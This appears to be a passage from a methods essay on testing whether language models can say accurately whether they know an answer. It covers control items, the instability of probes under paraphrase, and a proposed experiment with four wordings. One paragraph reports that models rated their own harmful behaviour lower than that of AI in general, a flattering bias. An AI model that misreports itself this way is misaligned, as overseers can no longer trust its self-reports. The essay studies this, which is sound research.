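Names from fiction can't replace newly invented ones, because a model may well have read about a city that exists only in a novel. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a separate group for this reason. Comparing the two is still useful, because a model that answers yes to fictional places and no to newly invented ones may be responding to familiarity rather than to whether the place exists.

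### Difficulty, subject and reasoning

A model can also score well by judging how hard questions are in general. *Difficulty-matched items* guard against this. The evaluator looks for pairs of questions on the same topic that other models answer correctly about equally often, but where the model under test gets one right and the other wrong. Among the pairs where the model says it knows just one of the answers, the evaluator counts how often it got that question right. A model that judges only general difficulty should score about 50%. Such pairs are hard to find when models mostly know the same facts, so the test needs a large pool of questions.

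*Strangers to Themselves* used a related control, which is to ask the same question about AI in general, for example "Would a capable AI model know which city David Soul comes from?" An evaluator should compare how well each set of replies separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, as well as how many yeses each contains. In that study, models reported rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference reflected a flattering bias rather than better self-knowledge, and a similar bias could make a model say yes more often when asked about its own knowledge.

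Models that reason in writing need a further check, because they may answer the question first and then report on their answer. The evaluator can switch the reasoning off where possible. Hasan and colleagues did this for Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-oss, they could only reduce the reasoning.

The evaluator can instead leave reasoning on, sort the replies by whether a city appears in the reasoning before the yes or no, and calculate d′ separately for the two groups. This is better when people will use the model with reasoning on, since a test without it wouldn't match how they use the model. Neither method rules out that the model worked out an answer without writing it down.

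### How unstable these probes are

Any single wording might be a lucky or unlucky choice, so the evaluator should also try paraphrases. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, show how much this matters. They compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question:

- the probability that the model gives to its answer
- the probability of being right that the model states when asked
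- a small program trained to read the model's internal activity
- an added option, "None of the above", which counts as not knowing if the model picks it
- a follow-up question on whether the model needs more information
- a follow-up question on whether its answer is true or false

They then made changes that shouldn't affect what the model knows. They inserted extra spaces, added a typo, shuffled the options or put one easy worked example before the question.

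Zhao and colleagues measure consistency by comparing which questions two versions of a probe mark as known and which they mark as unknown. For each label, they divide the number of questions that both versions give that label by the number that at least one version does. They then take the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays low if either result is low. Suppose each version marks 20 of 100 questions as unknown, and 10 of these are the same. The overlap for "unknown" is 10/30, or 0.33. Both versions mark 70 questions as known, and at least one marks 90, so the overlap for "known" is 70/90, or 0.78. The combined score is 0.47, even though the two versions agree on 80 questions.

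With Mistral-7B on MMLU, a set of academic questions, the "more information" probe scored 0.74 when Zhao and colleagues inserted spaces. When they added one worked example instead, the score fell to 0.04. In the example, the model answers an easy question, such as what the chemical symbol for water is, and then says "No", it doesn't need more information. They think the model may have copied that "No".

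The verdicts changed less than the fall in the score suggests. The model still gave the same verdict on 79% of the questions under the original prompt and the version with an example. The score collapsed because the model almost stopped saying that it needed more information, which left hardly any overlap among the unknown questions. But the probe is meant to find those questions, so in practice it had stopped working.

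Examples aren't always harmful. Wang and colleagues used a similar question but showed the model examples from its own record, some answered "No" and some "Yes". This raised the average score of their search system from 65.8 to 67.2 with InstructGPT, and from 67.9 to 69.3 with ChatGPT. An evaluator who uses examples should therefore include both answers and vary their order.

The methods also disagreed with each other. The lowest agreement was on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, again with Mistral-7B, where two pairs of methods gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions. One of these pairs was the model's stated probability and the "None of the above" option. The stated-probability probe marked 99.4% of the questions as unknown, while the "None of the above" probe marked 6.8%. With rates that far apart, the two could not have agreed on more than about 7% of the questions,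 even if they had ranked them identically from best known to least known.

So the 7% mainly shows that the methods used very different cut-offs. Zhao and colleagues report that their procedure for choosing a cut-off sometimes produced extreme values, such as 0.98. Such differences are a serious problem for anyone who acts on the verdicts, but they don't show that the methods rely on unrelated signals. Comparing the rankings, as AUROC does, would be a fairer test of that.

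Verdicts on individual questions can also change while the overall score stays the same. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the true-or-false probe's average score for detecting gaps was 0.50 with both the original prompt and the small changes. Yet when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options, the probe marked many different questions as unknown, with an overlap of only 0.46. An evaluator who tries several paraphrases should therefore report how often the verdict on each question changes, as well as the average score for each wording.

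The study covers multiple-choice questions and open models of up to 70 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may be more consistent, but size alone didn't guarantee consistency, since some of the probes did no better on this measure with the 70B Llama model than with the 3B one.

### One set of questions in four wordings

The prompts so far measure different things, but they don't show whether cancelling the request changes what a yes means. To find out, an evaluator could put the same questions to a model in four wordings, each in its own conversation:

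- **Direct:** "Which city does David Soul come from?"
- **Bare:** "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?"
- **Yes or no:** the bare question, then "Reply with Yes or No only."
- **Cancelled:** the yes-or-no version, with "Do not give the answer. This conversation ends with your reply." added.

The direct wording shows which questions the model can answer, and the bare wording shows how it responds when nothing restricts it. The yes-or-no and cancelled wordings differ only in whether they cancel the request, so neither includes the sentence about what counts as knowing.

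The questions should be hard enough that the model gets a fair number wrong. Otherwise there are too few chances for a false yes. The table shows the pattern to expect under each of four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Bare | Yes or no | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes the question literally | Most replies open with "yes" or "no", perhaps with the city added | Yes separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as in the cancelled version | Little change |
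| The model hears a request, which the yes-or-no rule doesn't cancel | Most replies give a city, right or wrong | Yes wherever the bare wording produced a city, right or wrong | Fewer yeses, mainly on questions that the model gets wrong |
| The model expects an announcement | Some replies are "No" or "Which?", even on questions that it can answer | "No" to some questions that it can answer | Many of those noes become yeses |
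| The model favours one word | Either word may open the replies | The favoured word is about equally common on right and wrong answers | Little change |

Suppose the model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly. In the yes-or-no version, it answers yes for 114 of those 120 and for 64 of the 80 it gets wrong, so the hit rate is 95%, the false-alarm rate is 80% and d′ is 0.80. In the cancelled version, it answers yes for 108 of the 120 and 32 of the 80, so the rates are 90% and 40% and d′ is about 1.5. Most of the yeses that disappeared were false (32 of 38), as the request hypothesis predicts.

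If the added words had only made the model more cautious, d′ would have stayed at 0.80. With the same 32 false yeses, the model would have said yes to only about 85 of the questions it could answer. The total number of yeses falls in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Small changes in wording can matter a lot, so a difference between two prompts proves little by itself. The evaluator should write several paraphrases of the yes-or-no version and several of the cancelled one. The results support the request hypothesis only if answers differ more between the two groups than among the paraphrases within each group.

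Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. The model might have taken the question literally, the yes-or-no rule might have cancelled the request on its own, or the model might have ignored the extra sentences. If the model nearly always names a city in reply to the bare wording but answers the yes-or-no and cancelled versions alike, the yes-or-no rule was probably enough to cancel the request.

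No published study appears to have run this experiment. Park and colleagues compared the direct question, a yes-or-no version and the "I don't know" format, but gave only a few examples of replies to an unrestricted "Do you know the answer?" The closest study may be *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests AI systems that handle email. It words the same request in many indirect ways, such as wondering whether the reader happens to know something. But all of those wordings are meant to get the information, so the study can't show what happens when the asker doesn't want it.

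### Is explicit wording too artificial?

One objection to the cancelled wording is that users don't talk this way. Someone who asks "Do you know a good way to remove rust?" wants the method and wouldn't add "Do not give the answer," so a model's score on this wording may not predict whether it misleads users or causes them trouble.

The objection is right for some purposes. An evaluator who wants to know what users will experience should test the wordings that users write, let the model reply freely, and check whether its answers are correct. It may hardly matter then whether the model could have accurately said yes, because the user gets an answer and can judge the model by that.

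In other settings, the explicit wording is the normal one. When software uses a model to decide whether to run a search, the developer doesn't have to phrase the question as a user would and can write whatever prompt works best. The right test uses the exact prompt that the software sends, including any examples and format rules, because Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the model could respond differently even to a close paraphrase.

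The artificial wording also helps explain failures in ordinary use. If a model wrongly says yes to the bare question but answers accurately when the evaluator cancels the request, it can tell what it knows, and the developer may only need to change the prompt. If its yeses are just as unreliable after cancellation, rewording alone is less likely to help, and training in self-report may be a better use of effort.
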